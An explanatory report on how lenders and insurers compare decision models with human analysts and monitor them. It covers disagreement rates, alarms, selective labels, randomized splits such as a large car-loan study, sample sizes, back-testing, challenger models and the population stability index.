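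For insurance claims, the firm also has to choose how close two amounts must be to count as the same. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of language models on motor, property and health claims, allows a gap of only one unit of currency or 0.01% of the payout, whichever is larger. Six models, none of them among the strongest now available, decided correctly whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, and got both the decision and the amount right in 48% to 73%. A firm that allowed a 5% gap would probably find a lower disagreement rate on the same claims.

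### People also disagree with each other

A 15% disagreement rate between a model and an analyst is hard to judge without knowing how often two analysts would disagree. Managers tend to underestimate how much expert judgments vary. The median guess among 828 executives was 10%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. When staff at an insurance company assessed identical cases, the median difference was 55% between underwriters' prices and 43% between claims adjusters' payouts.

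Experts can agree much more often when the task is well defined. In InsClaimBench, two pairs of claims experts judged sample cases without seeing the reference answers, and the members of each pair agreed about 91% of the time, with kappas of 0.82 and 0.81. But a language model had generated those cases from explicit rules, and real claims files are probably messier, so a firm should measure how often its own staff agree on its own cases.

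A lender usually cannot use old records to measure how often its analysts disagree with each other. As De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) point out in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, organisations often record only one expert's decision per case, and experts don't receive cases at random. An analyst on the night shift, for example, may see different customers from a colleague who works days. The lender therefore has to send some of its sample to two analysts without telling either. If 100 of the 400 monthly cases get a second analyst, the lender will have 1,200 pairs of decisions after a year, enough to estimate the disagreement rate to within about two percentage points.

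If analysts disagree with each other on 14% of applications, a model that disagrees with them on 15% differs from them about as much as another analyst would. If analysts disagree with each other on only 5% and the model still disagrees with them on 15%, the model is doing something that no analyst does, and the lender should find out what it is. A model can even agree with analysts more often than they agree with each other, because it always gives the same answer to the same file, while each analyst's answers can vary from day to day.

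### What the senior panel should see

Senior underwriters then decide the disputed cases. To keep them impartial, the firm should hide which decision came from the model and, ideally, have them decide each case before seeing either decision.

Many disagreements turn out not to matter. In the study of cancer records, two experts initially agreed on about 65% of 500 answers in the main group of patients. Reviewers judged about three-quarters of the disagreements to be equivalent answers or clinically insignificant differences, and only 8% to be clinically significant. In credit decisions, "approve" and "decline" are never equivalent, but a panel may well find that many disputed applicants were so close to the cutoff that either decision was reasonable. The panel should have a way to record that.

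Following up disagreements can also show that a new system finds cases the old one missed. The HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) describes a bank looking for companies that launder money through their accounts. Its machine-learning model gave a high-risk rating to 42% of the customers that the older rules had rated as medium risk. The bank escalated 70% of these reclassified customers for investigation and closed its relationship with at least 28% of them. (The report says 40% of "these", which could mean all the reclassified customers or only those escalated.) The bank compared the model with rules rather than with people, and only followed up customers whom the model rated as riskier, so the comparison could not show how many criminals the model had overlooked.

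The panel should also review some cases where the person and the model agreed, because both can be wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that experts may agree with one another because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and a model trained on their past decisions can learn the same error. For example, analysts who distrust irregular incomes may agree with such a model that a freelance translator is a bad risk. If the panel saw only disagreements, nobody would look at her application again.

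In the example of 1,000 applications, the panel might side with the person in 80 of the 150 disputes and with the model in 70. By its judgment, the model made 80 mistakes and the person 70. The lender also sends the panel a tenth of the 850 agreed cases, or 85, and the panel rejects the shared answer in four. That suggests about 40 shared mistakes across all 850, which raises the totals to 120 for the model and 110 for the person. But four mistakes in 85 cases could mean anywhere from about 10 to about 100 in the full 850, so the lender should pool several months of results before relying on the estimate. All of these counts also depend on the panel's opinions, however senior its members are.

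A model can also reach the same decision as a human through faulty reasoning. In InsClaimBench, the best model judged 95% of individual rules correctly, but no model got every applicable rule right in more than 37% of cases, and some payouts were correct despite wrong intermediate judgments. A model that pays the right amount for the wrong reason may pay the wrong amount on a later claim where the reason affects the result. When a model gives its reasons, the panel should read them even if the decision looks right.

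### Results for different customers

A low overall disagreement rate can hide a high rate in a small group. For example, a person and the model might both decide 400 applications in a month. If they disagree on 40% of the 20 that come from a chain of used-car lots and 15% of the other 380, the overall rate is 16.25%, which looks harmless.

Hu and Kocisak suggest that life insurers split their results by factors such as age, sex, tobacco use, policy size and type, risk class, sales channel and source of evidence. In Seeman and Herzog's data, for example, wrong risk classes raised expected deaths over 1.25 times as much for men as for women, and the effect grew with age. The effect shrank as policies got larger, perhaps because insurers demand more evidence and use more human review for large sums.

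A lender would want to add groups that the law protects, where it can lawfully identify them, and any type of customer it hasn't served before. Small groups take longer to give reliable results. If the lender reviews 20 cases a month from the used-car lots and the true disagreement rate is 15%, the rate it measures over a quarter's 60 cases would often fall anywhere between 10% and 20% by chance. A lender that checks 20 groups, each with a one-in-twenty chance of a false warning, should expect about one false warning per round of checks. It can reduce false warnings by requiring stronger evidence before it acts, or by drawing extra cases the following month from any group that triggered a warning.

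### Turning disagreement into an alarm

Once a lender knows its normal disagreement rate, it can look for changes. The rate will vary by chance from month to month, by an amount that depends on the number of cases. With a normal rate of 15% and 400 cases a month decided by both a human and the model, the standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400), or about 1.8 percentage points. A common convention is to raise an alarm at three standard errors above normal, which here is about 20.4%, or 82 disagreements. A false alarm would then occur only once in several decades.

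Keeping false alarms this rare makes detection slow. If the true disagreement rate rises by a third, to 20%, the alarm has roughly a 40% chance of going off each month, so there is about a 20% chance that the lender gets no alarm for three months. If the true rate rises to only 17%, the average wait is over two years.

A cumulative-sum chart detects small, lasting changes sooner because it adds up evidence from month to month. The lender normally sees 60 disagreements a month and would see 68 at a rate of 17%, so it uses the midpoint, 64, as its reference number. Each month it adds the number of disagreements minus 64 to a running total, resets the total to zero if it goes negative, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds 31.

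For example, six months might bring 70, 66, 73, 69, 71 and 68 disagreements. None is close to 82, so the monthly limit stays silent. The running total goes 6, 8, 17, 22, 29, 33 and sets off the alarm in the sixth month. The approximate waits for the two methods are:

| True disagreement rate | Average wait with the monthly limit | Average wait with the cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (no change) | over 40 years | over 40 years |
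| 17% | 26 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 2–3 months | 2–3 months |

Both methods depend on a good estimate of the normal disagreement rate. A single sample of 1,000 applications with 150 disagreements is compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 17%. If the true rate had always been 17%, the cumulative sum would give a false alarm about every eight months, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. A lender should therefore collect several thousand cases decided by both a human and the model before it sets the threshold, or recalculate the threshold as cases come in during a period it has good reason to think was stable.

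A sudden fall in disagreement is also worth investigating. The model may have improved, or a software update may have started showing analysts the model's score.

### Finding out what changed

An alarm shows that the analysts and the model now disagree more often, but the cause could be the model, the analysts or the applicants. A software update may have changed how the model reads the income field. A manager worried about losses may have told analysts to be stricter. Or the lender may have signed up that chain of used-car lots. Each problem needs a different remedy. If the analysts had changed, retraining the model would be a mistake, especially on their recent decisions. One of the Hong Kong banks in the HKMA's 2023 case studies requires its staff to investigate the cause when a model's output drifts from what they expect.

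The lender can separate these causes by keeping a set of old applications unchanged and having both the model and the analysts decide them again. Because the applications stay the same, any different answer must come from the model or the analysts. An unaltered conventional scoring model will give the same answers as before, so even one different answer points to a change in the model or its software. Generative models can vary between runs, so a firm that uses one needs to know how much its answers normally vary.

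People also judge the same case differently at different times. Collins, summarising research, reports that when pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsy twice, the correlation between their two ratings was only 0.63. For programmers who estimated the same project twice, it was 0.7. A lender should therefore expect its analysts to reverse some old decisions. It needs to know how many they reverse when nothing has changed, and whether the reversals go mostly one way.

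In a quiet period, a lender might have its analysts decide 300 old applications again and find that they reverse 24 of their earlier decisions, 12 in each direction. After an alarm, the lender repeats the test. The model makes the same 300 decisions as before, but the analysts reverse 39 of theirs, turning 33 approvals into declines and six declines into approvals. The analysts have become stricter, and the lender can ask them why. They may be following a new policy that nobody built into the model.

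If the model and the analysts still decide the old files as they did before, the applicants have probably changed. The lender can check whether the new disagreements come mostly from one dealer or one kind of customer, and look for supporting evidence in measures of the applicant mix, such as the population stability index. It should also check that analysts aren't getting information on live cases that the old files don't contain.

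Munich Re has used past applications for a related purpose, to test what electronic health records would add to underwriting. Its underwriters assessed more than 800 applications with different amounts of evidence. Because the applicants were the same each time, Munich Re could attribute differences in the results to the records. With the records, accelerated underwriting could settle 79% of applications without traditional medical evidence, up from 68%. The records also led to a decline for 4% of applications and a referral to an underwriter for 8% that would otherwise have received an accelerated offer. Munich Re used a random sample of 144 of these applications in a later study. One of the Hong Kong banks makes a similar comparison between models, running the current version and a proposed replacement on the same data before it switches.

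A fixed set of cases becomes less useful with repeated use. Analysts start to recognise memorable files, and developers who keep checking a model against the same 300 applications may unintentionally tune it to them. The set also lacks the kinds of customer the lender has only just begun to serve. Replacing a tenth of the files each quarter would keep the set reasonably fresh while leaving enough old files for comparison. Analysts should see the files a few at a time, mixed in with live work and with the dates disguised, because they may decide a case more carefully if they know it is a test.

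## Comparing results when people and the model decide different cases

When analysts and a model decide the same applications, the lender learns where they differ but still relies on opinion to judge who was right. Repayment is better evidence. A lender can send some applications to analysts and the rest to the model, then compare how the two sets of loans turn out. This comparison tests only the approvals, because declined applicants have no loan to repay.

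### What the lender cannot see

Suppose analysts and a model each decide 1,000 applications. In each group, 900 applicants would repay a loan and 100 would default.

| | Analysts | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 485 | 768 |
| Approved and defaulted | 15 | 32 |
| Declined, would have repaid (unseen) | 415 | 132 |
| Declined, would have defaulted (unseen) | 85 | 68 |
| Default rate among approved applicants | 3% | 4% |

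The analysts achieved their 3% default rate by declining half of all applicants, including 415 who would have repaid. The model made 283 more loans that were repaid and 17 more that defaulted. If a repaid loan earns the lender $1,500 and a default costs it $10,000, the model's approvals earned $832,000 and the analysts' earned $577,500. A manager who looked only at default rates would still prefer the analysts. An analyst who approved only a handful of applicants with spotless records could get the default rate close to zero but would earn the lender almost nothing.

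Comparing default rates can also be unfair to analysts who receive only referrals. Their loans might default four times as often as the model's, even if they handled every file better than the model would have.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the selective-labels problem as a graduate student, while advising a company that wanted to use machine learning for very small loans. Loan officers had made all the past decisions. When the model would have rejected a borrower the officers had approved, repayment records showed whether that borrower defaulted. When it would have approved someone the officers had declined, there was no loan and so no repayment record. The company could therefore check whether the model would have avoided bad loans, but it struggled to tell whether it could safely use the model to lend to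 more people.

If the analysts knew something that isn't in the file, an evaluator can't assume that declined applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with similar files. For example, two applicants may have identical scores and incomes, but an analyst who phones both dealers learns that one applicant has just lost his job, and declines him. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that several earlier methods for testing models on such records assumed that no unrecorded information of this kind had affected the decisions. Without that assumption, old records often support only a range of possible results for the model.

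### Strict and lenient analysts

Differences between analysts can supply some of the missing outcomes. A lenient analyst lends to some people whom a strict colleague would decline, so the lender learns whether they repay. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses this idea in a method called contraction and tests it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

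Suppose a lender randomly assigns 1,000 applications each to a lenient analyst and a strict one. The lenient analyst approves 900 applicants, of whom 63 default. The strict analyst approves 700, of whom 35 default. To test the model against the strict analyst, the lender has it rank the lenient analyst's 900 borrowers by risk and then removes the 200 ranked riskiest. If 24 of the remaining 700 defaulted, compared with the strict analyst's 35, the model has done better at the same approval rate. A gap this small could be due to chance, so a real test would need many more applications.

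Similar comparisons have been influential in research on bail, where judges also differ in leniency. According to Feng and colleagues, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a model to predict crime by defendants awaiting trial and suggested that using it in place of judges could greatly increase welfare.

Contraction works only if strict and lenient analysts get the same kind of applicant. If the lenient analyst deals with franchised dealers and the strict one with used-car lots, their customers may explain the difference in defaults. The method also cannot test a model that approves more people than the most lenient analyst. The test leaves out the 100 applicants that analyst declined, because nobody knows how they would have repaid. If the model would have approved many of them, the 700 borrowers left in the test are not the 700 it would have chosen. A lender that has trained its analysts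 to apply one rulebook strictly may find that they differ too little for the method to work.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) also uses differences between decision-makers. It treats cases as assigned roughly at random, because decision-makers often assess similar pools of people. Even so, it calls the assumptions needed to determine a model's exact error rate "overly strong".

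### Approving some applicants at random

A lender can obtain the missing outcomes directly by approving, at random, some applicants it would normally decline. For *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022) worked with a Nigerian company that did this. The company lends through a smartphone app and scores applicants on data from their phones. Its trial included 46,937 people who installed the app between August 2019 and February 2020. The company approved a random half of them regardless of score, unless the application raised a fraud flag, and held the other half to its usual minimum score. It also randomized the size of first offers, from about $3 to $36. Loans were typically due after 28 days.

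The trial tested whether such loans help the people who take them. It did not compare the scoring model with human loan officers, but its design would suit such a comparison. The design produces repayment records for people at every score, so a lender could see how quickly defaults rise as scores fall below its cutoff. Analysts could review the same applications without seeing the scores, and the lender could then check whether the applicants they favoured repaid more often than those the model favoured.

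The Nigerian trial was cheap because the loans were small. The average first loan among surveyed borrowers was about $15, so 1,000 such loans would have cost the company about $15,000 if nobody had repaid. A car lender faces much larger losses. If it approves 200 declined applicants at random, a fifth of them default, and each default costs $10,000, it loses $400,000, partly offset by interest from the other borrowers. It also learns the group's default rate only to within about 5.5 percentage points. Approving applicants just below its cutoff, or those on whom the model and the analysts disagree, would teach it more useful information because it might realistically change those decisions.

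Random approval also affects borrowers, who may lose the car and damage their credit record if they can't repay the loan. In a study in Nigeria, people approved regardless of score reported better well-being after about three months, and the researchers found no substantial harm. This is only slightly reassuring for a $27,000 car loan that takes six years to repay.

### What a random split makes comparable

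In a random split, chance decides whether a person or the model handles each application, so the two groups should contain a similar mix of applicants. The lender can then compare people with the model even though it still doesn't know which declined applicants would have repaid.

The opening example shows why. Each side should receive about the same number of people who would repay. The model lent to 768 of them and the analysts to 485, so the model must have turned away 283 fewer. It also lent to 17 more people who defaulted. Overall, the model made 266 fewer mistakes than the analysts, even though the lender cannot count either side's total. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result for two ways of deciding whose decisions both take effect on randomly assigned cases.

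For the subtraction to work, the lender has to count every application each side received, including those that never became loans. An approval also has to mean the same thing on both sides. If analysts offer a borrower 15% interest and the model offers 19%, the borrower might repay at 15% but default at 19%, or might reject either offer and go to a competitor.

### Two million car-loan applications

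Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a large American car lender that randomly split loan applications between underwriters and an automated system. The system, launched in 2013, could replace the underwriters completely, but the lender kept both running and gave each application a 50% chance of going to one or the other. The split covered about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships in 40 states and led to about 140,000 loans (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021, conference slides).

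The model was simple by current standards. It combined a borrower's risk factors in a single equation, with weights from a regression on the risk of default. The human underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into risk tiers, with an interest rate for each tier. Most borrowers were risky. The average interest rate was about 19%, and almost a quarter of the loans defaulted.

The model's loans earned 10.2% more profit than loans underwritten by people. For every $100 lent, the lender made about $29.10 in today's money on the model's loans and $26.40 on the others. The model's loans also defaulted 6.8% less often, at a rate 1.6 percentage points below the roughly 23.5% for loans underwritten by people. Their interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher on average. Borrowers in both groups paid off their loans early about equally often. When borrowers defaulted, the lender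 recovered slightly more from selling the car if the model had made the loan.

About four in ten loans were still running when the data ended, so their profit is partly forecast by a model that Jansen and colleagues trained on more than 15 years of the lender's older loans. But the main result doesn't depend on these forecasts. Among the roughly 19,000 loans whose full terms had passed, the model's loans earned 2.5 points more profit and defaulted 1.7 points less often.

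Underwriters at this lender did worst on difficult loans, where defenders of human underwriting often argue that people are most useful. People and the model performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but on riskier and more complex ones the underwriters' results fell sharply while the model's remained fairly steady. Jansen and colleagues measured a loan's complexity by how far off default forecasts tend to be for loans of that kind. The table gives the model's lead in profit, in percentage points, with borrowers divided into thirds by credit score and by debt relative to income.

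| | High debts | Medium debts | Low debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low credit score | 5.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Medium credit score | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| High credit score | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The model did better than people in every group of borrowers, including those with high scores and low debts. Its advantage seems to depend more on how hard a loan is to predict than on how risky it is. When Jansen and colleagues accounted for both, the advantage grew with complexity but not with the likelihood of default.

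The gap was also unusually wide just below one of the lender's own limits. High-risk borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value needed an exception and had to pay a higher rate. Underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract plus quarterly pay linked to how their loans performed, according to Indarte (2021), who discussed the paper at a conference. An underwriter competing for a dealer's business therefore had a reason to favor risky borrowers at 124.9%, because the rules still allowed an attractive offer.

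Human-underwritten loans did cluster just below 125%, and the borrowers there had lower credit scores, heavier debts and more past bankruptcies than the model's borrowers. The model's lead in profit rose to 7.5 points at the cutoff. Its advantage in defaults over the first three years was 8 percentage points larger there than on nearby loans.

Indarte asks whether incentives could also explain the results on complex loans, since complicated files may be easier to manipulate. If so, the lender could have closed some of the gap by changing how it paid its underwriters. The experiment compared the model with people working under one pay scheme and rulebook, so underwriters elsewhere may do better or worse.

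### Testing the inference from the car loans

The lender randomly assigned applications to the model or to underwriters, but Jansen and colleagues compared only the resulting loans. An application became a loan only if it was approved and the lender's bid then beat those of other lenders, which happened for about 7% of applications. The two sets of loans could therefore differ because the model and the underwriters approved different people, or because dealers accepted different bids.

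This matters for the lender's total profit. If loans were of similar size, the model could have funded about 9% fewer than the underwriters and still matched their total profit, because it earned more per loan. It probably stayed within that margin, since it underwrote 49% of the 122,000 loans for which the appendix also has data on the area around the dealership. This is only a rough comparison, because it assumes that the lender split applications evenly between the model and the underwriters throughout.

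Indarte wanted to see the characteristics of rejected applicants, to confirm that the model and the people had received similar applicants, and suggested checking dates that should not influence a lending decision. In the published appendix, the model's lead is still 2.4 points after adjusting for the day of the week, the day of the month and a long list of borrower, car and loan characteristics. This is reassuring about the loans that were made, but it cannot replace data on rejected applications. The lack of that data also limits what can be concluded about fairness. The model's lead in profit didn't vary with the racial make-up of the workforce around the dealership, but either the model or the people could have declined more good applicants from some group without it being visible in the data.

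The model also charged higher interest rates, which complicates the comparison. On a 69-month loan at about 19%, an extra 0.44 points of interest brings in at most $1.70 for every $100 lent, and less once some borrowers default or repay early. The higher rates could therefore explain much of the $2.70 difference in profit, but probably not all of it. Dealers' markups don't explain it, since the difference was about $3 on loans without a markup.

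The lower default rate is better evidence that the model judged risk well. Higher interest rates make loans harder to repay and tend to drive away the borrowers with the best alternatives, so the model's rates should, if anything, have increased its defaults. Stricter approval could have reduced defaults, as in the opening example, but the model would then have made far fewer loans than the underwriters.

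Lastly, the loans date from 2013 to 2019, when the American economy grew steadily. An equation based on past loans is likely to do well while borrowers keep behaving as they did, and the experiment didn't test the people or the equation in a shock like the pandemic. Indarte also doubts that the result would carry over to every kind of credit. Small-business lending depends more on information that is hard to put into a file. With car loans, many borrowers need the car to get to work, so they may keep paying at a high interest rate that would lead other borrowers to stop.

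### How many loans a comparison needs

Few lenders have 140,000 loans to compare, and a comparison with fewer loans can easily miss a difference that matters. Suppose 5% of the analysts' loans default and 6% of the model's do. On 10,000 loans, that is a difference of 100 defaults. The lender wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and only a 5% chance of a false positive if there is no difference.

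Each loan either defaults or doesn't, so its variance is the default rate times one minus that rate: 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the analysts' loans and 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564 for the model's. With *n* loans on each side, the variance of the difference between the two measured rates is (0.0475 + 0.0564) / *n*. To meet both requirements, the true difference of 0.01 has to be about 2.8 standard errors, where 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Solving for *n* gives:

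*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0475 + 0.0564) / 0.01² ≈ 8,150 loans on each side

If people decide only a small share of the loans, the model's group is much larger and adds little uncertainty to the comparison, so the lender needs fewer human-decided loans but far more loans in total. The last column of the table assumes the lender makes 3,000 loans a month.

| Share decided by people | Human-decided loans | All loans | Months of lending |
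|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8,150 | 16,300 | 5 |
| 20% | 4,800 | 24,200 | 8 |
| 10% | 4,200 | 42,200 | 14 |
| 5% | 4,000 | 79,200 | 26 |

With a human share of 5%, the lender needs more than two years to make enough loans, and then has to wait to see whether the last of them default. Adding model-decided loans barely helps at that share, because even with an unlimited number of them the lender would still need about 3,700 human-decided loans. If the analysts' loans are the ones that default at 6%, the lender needs about 4,600 human-decided loans out of a total of 92,500.

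The size of the difference matters even more. Distinguishing 6% from 4% takes about 1,900 loans on each side, while distinguishing 6% from 5.5% takes 34,000. A small lender may make too few loans in a year to detect the smaller difference, and would then learn almost nothing from finding "no significant difference."

These figures are also optimistic because they treat every loan as independent. Loans from the same dealer or the same month tend to default together. For two equal groups with the number of loans and the default rate in Jansen and colleagues' study, the simple formula gives a standard error of about 0.22 percentage points. Their reported standard error, which allows for clustering by dealer and month, is about 0.4 points. The required sample grows with the square of the standard error, so similar clustering would raise it from 8,150 loans a side to roughly 25,000.

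The lender can compare results sooner by using missed payments, which are more common than defaults and happen earlier. If 10% of the analysts' borrowers and 12% of the model's fall a month behind, the lender can detect the difference with about 3,800 loans on each side, before allowing for clustering. But many late borrowers catch up, so a side that lends to people with irregular incomes may have more late payments without losing more money.

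### Replacing some deciders and keeping others

Even if the model beats the analysts on average, some analysts may be better than the model. Feng and colleagues devised a formal test for deciding which individuals to replace and applied it to Chinese doctors who assessed couples for risky pregnancies.

In lending, the test uses two rates for each analyst, the fraction of would-be defaulters the analyst declines and the fraction of good applicants the analyst declines by mistake. Suppose an analyst declines 60% of would-be defaulters and 30% of good applicants. The lender can make its model stricter or more lenient by moving the cutoff. At one setting, the model also declines 30% of good applicants but declines 70% of would-be defaulters. At a more lenient setting, it declines 60% of would-be defaulters, as the analyst does, but only 22% of good applicants. Any setting between these two is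 better than the analyst on both rates, so the model does better however the lender weighs the two kinds of mistake.

But the analyst's rates are only estimates. If 24 of 400 applicants were would-be defaulters, the measured 60% has a standard error of ten percentage points, so the analyst's true rate could easily be at least as high as the model's 70%. Feng and colleagues therefore calculate a range of plausible values for each person's two rates. In the stricter version of their test, the model replaces a person only if a single setting of the model beats every combination of rates in that range. A person who isn't replaced may be good at the job, or may have decided too few cases for the test to show that the model is better.

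Feng and colleagues found that a less conservative version of their model outperformed 46.1% of the doctors. The share was higher among doctors who had worked only in township clinics (51.2%) than among those who had worked only in county hospitals (39.8%). The researchers then used separate data to test a mixed system, in which the model replaced the weaker doctors and the others kept deciding. It caught 46.6% more of the risky pregnancies than the doctors had alone, with 10.1% fewer false alarms. The model was far from perfect, which suggests that many of the doctors it replaced were quite weak.

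The test assumes that each person applies a consistent standard to all cases and doesn't learn during the period studied. An analyst who is lenient with favourite dealers would violate the first assumption. Missing outcomes are a more serious obstacle for lenders. The researchers knew the outcome of every pregnancy, whatever the doctor had predicted, but a lender doesn't know how many good applicants an analyst has declined. It therefore can't calculate either rate without approving some declined applicants at random or making further assumptions.

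### People, the model, or both

A lender may also want to know whether its analysts would decide better if they saw the model's recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues answer this kind of question by randomising whether the person deciding a case sees the recommendation. A person makes every decision, so the method can be used where the law forbids letting a model decide or the lender considers it too risky.

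One study compared judges with an algorithm in bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of roughly 1,900 cases, chosen at random, the judge received the algorithm's recommendation either to release the defendant without a deposit or to require cash bail. Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it 5.6 percentage points more often, but their decisions were no more accurate. The algorithm would have done worse than the judges if it had decided alone, mostly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model would also have done worse than the judges. These results are almost the reverse of those from car lending, and a lender has little reason to assume that either set applies to its own staff and model.

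*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment with lenders that relied on an outside company's credit-scoring model. A random half of the lenders got a slider that let them adjust the model's score using their own judgment. According to Jansen and colleagues, a later version of the study found that human discretion improved somewhat on the model's recommendations. These lenders started from the model's score, whereas the car lender's underwriters worked without one, so people could improve on the model in this study and still do worse than the model in the car-loan study.

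Ben-Michael and colleagues can also estimate a range for how a model would do alone, even though it never decided a case. D'Amour explains that the width of the range depends on the applicants whom people declined and the model would have approved. In the earlier example of 1,000 applications decided by both, only the model approved 100 applicants and only the analysts approved another 50. Suppose the analysts' decisions took effect and five of those 50 borrowers defaulted. On these 50, the model would have made 40 more mistakes than the analysts, because it would have avoided five bad loans but missed 45 good ones. The other 100 applicants never got a loan, so we don't know whether they would have repaid. Overall, the model would have made between 60 fewer mistakes than the analysts, if all 100 would have repaid, and 140 more, if all would have defaulted.

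Such a wide range doesn't settle much by itself, but the lender can now see that it needs to find out how many of the 100 would have defaulted. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the model is better than the analysts as long as that number is below 30. If a default costs ten times as much as a missed good loan, the break-even point falls to between nine and ten. The lender can find out whether the number is above or below the break-even point by approving a random sample of applicants from this group alone.

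## The case for monitoring outcomes and whole processes instead

A model that makes better decisions than a lender's analysts has to disagree with them on some applications. Suppose the analysts decide 15% of applications wrongly and a new model gets every one right. The model would disagree with the analysts on 15% of applications, while a model that copied all their mistakes would never disagree with them. A lender that chose models by their agreement with people would choose the copy. Models can outperform people in practice, as in Jansen and colleagues' car-lending experiment, where the model made more profitable loans than the underwriters did.

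Critics of human comparison therefore prefer outcome monitoring, judging a model by what happened afterwards, such as defaults. American bank regulators take a similar approach in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They describe "outcomes analysis" as comparing a model's outputs with real-world outcomes, and they recommend using outcomes to evaluate expert judgment when a model's design relies heavily on it. They also mention benchmarking a model against other models, but not against people's decisions.

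### Back-testing and early missed payments

In back-testing, a lender compares a model's past predictions with what borrowers went on to do. Here is an example with 10,000 loans:

| Score band | Loans | Predicted default rate | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 52 |
| Medium risk | 3,000 | 3% | 90 | 94 |
| High risk | 2,000 | 8% | 160 | 214 |
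| All | 10,000 | 3% | 300 | 360 |

Defaults are 20% above the prediction, and nearly all of the excess is in the high-risk band. If loans defaulted independently, the standard deviation for that band would be about 12 defaults, so an excess of 54 is very unlikely to be luck. The lender can charge these borrowers more or approve fewer of them, and leave the other bands alone.

Comparing defaults by band can also reveal a fault when the total looks right. If each band had produced 100 defaults, the total would have matched the prediction exactly, but low-risk borrowers would have defaulted at twice the predicted rate, and high-risk borrowers at 5% instead of 8%. The lender would have charged low-risk borrowers too little and high-risk borrowers too much.

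Back-testing defaults is slow, so lenders also track how many borrowers miss a payment in the first few months. They group loans by the month they were made and compare each group with earlier ones at the same age. Otherwise, growth in lending can hide a problem. Suppose 5% of a lender's 10,000 older loans are behind, and it adds 10,000 new loans of which only 1% are behind so far. The overall rate drops to 3%, although no borrower has become more reliable.

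Suppose the lender makes 3,000 loans a month, and 60 of those borrowers (2%) normally miss a payment within three months. If 90 borrowers from a new model's first month miss a payment in that time, the number is about four standard deviations above normal. The lender would know this four months after launch, much sooner than it could count a year's defaults.

### Challenger models

A challenger model scores the same applications as the model in use, but the lender doesn't act on its scores. Once the loans have aged, the lender can check which model ranked borrowers better.

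In the back-testing example, the current model put 2,000 loans in its high-risk band, including those of 214 of the 360 defaulters. Suppose a challenger model's 2,000 riskiest loans included 244 defaulters, 190 of whom the current model also caught. Then the current model alone caught 24 defaulters and the challenger alone caught 54. If the two models were equally good, these 78 defaulters would have split about evenly between them. A split of 24 to 54 is more than three standard deviations from even, so the challenger is probably better at identifying defaulters.

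This comparison tends to be unfair to the model in use. The lender has already rejected the applicants that model scored worst, so the comparison leaves out the benefit of avoiding them. The lender can run a fairer test by using the challenger to decide a small random share of new applications, just as it can compare people with a model by splitting applications between them at random.

A challenger model can score every application for very little money, whereas analysts might have time for 2% of them. The lender can also track the disagreement rate between the two models, using the same alarms it would use for a model and a person. But developers often train both models on the same past loans and feed them the same data. If a credit bureau starts recording some debts late, both models will receive a clean credit file and approve the applicant.

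### The population stability index

The population stability index measures how far the mix of applicants has moved from an earlier baseline, such as the data used to build the model. The lender divides applicants into score bands and adds up one term for each band:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

A band that hasn't changed contributes zero. A band that has grown or shrunk always contributes a positive amount, because the difference and the logarithm have the same sign. Suppose the shares move from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 30% and 30%:

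| Score band | Old share | New share | Difference | Logarithm of the ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium risk | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High risk | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | | | | | 0.063 |

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change, and above 0.25 a large one. A lender that followed this rule would not act on an index of 0.06. But if it lent to all these applicants, and each band defaulted at the rate predicted in the back-testing example, its overall default rate would rise from 3% to 3.7%, an increase of almost a quarter.

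The rule also doesn't adjust for the number of applicants. With 20,000 applications a month, chance alone would almost never produce an index of 0.06. With ten bands and only 100 applications from a new chain of dealers, chance alone would produce about 0.09 on average. The index also doesn't distinguish a shift towards safer applicants from a shift towards riskier ones. If the shares had moved to 60%, 30% and 10%, the applicants would have become safer, but the index would be higher, at about 0.09. A lender should therefore look at which bands changed, as well as the total.

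The index needs no repayment records or analysts, so a lender can calculate it every day. The lender can also calculate it for individual inputs, such as income or the age of the car, to find out what has changed.

### What these measures miss

People who want to keep a human share reply that outcomes arrive late, and that measures of the applicant mix miss some of the worst problems. Suppose applicants stay at 50%, 30% and 20% across the three bands, but a recession doubles the default rate in each band. The index is zero because the mix hasn't changed, so the lender has to wait for missed payments to detect the problem. If it makes 3,000 loans a month and takes four months to notice, it will have made 12,000 loans under the old assumptions.

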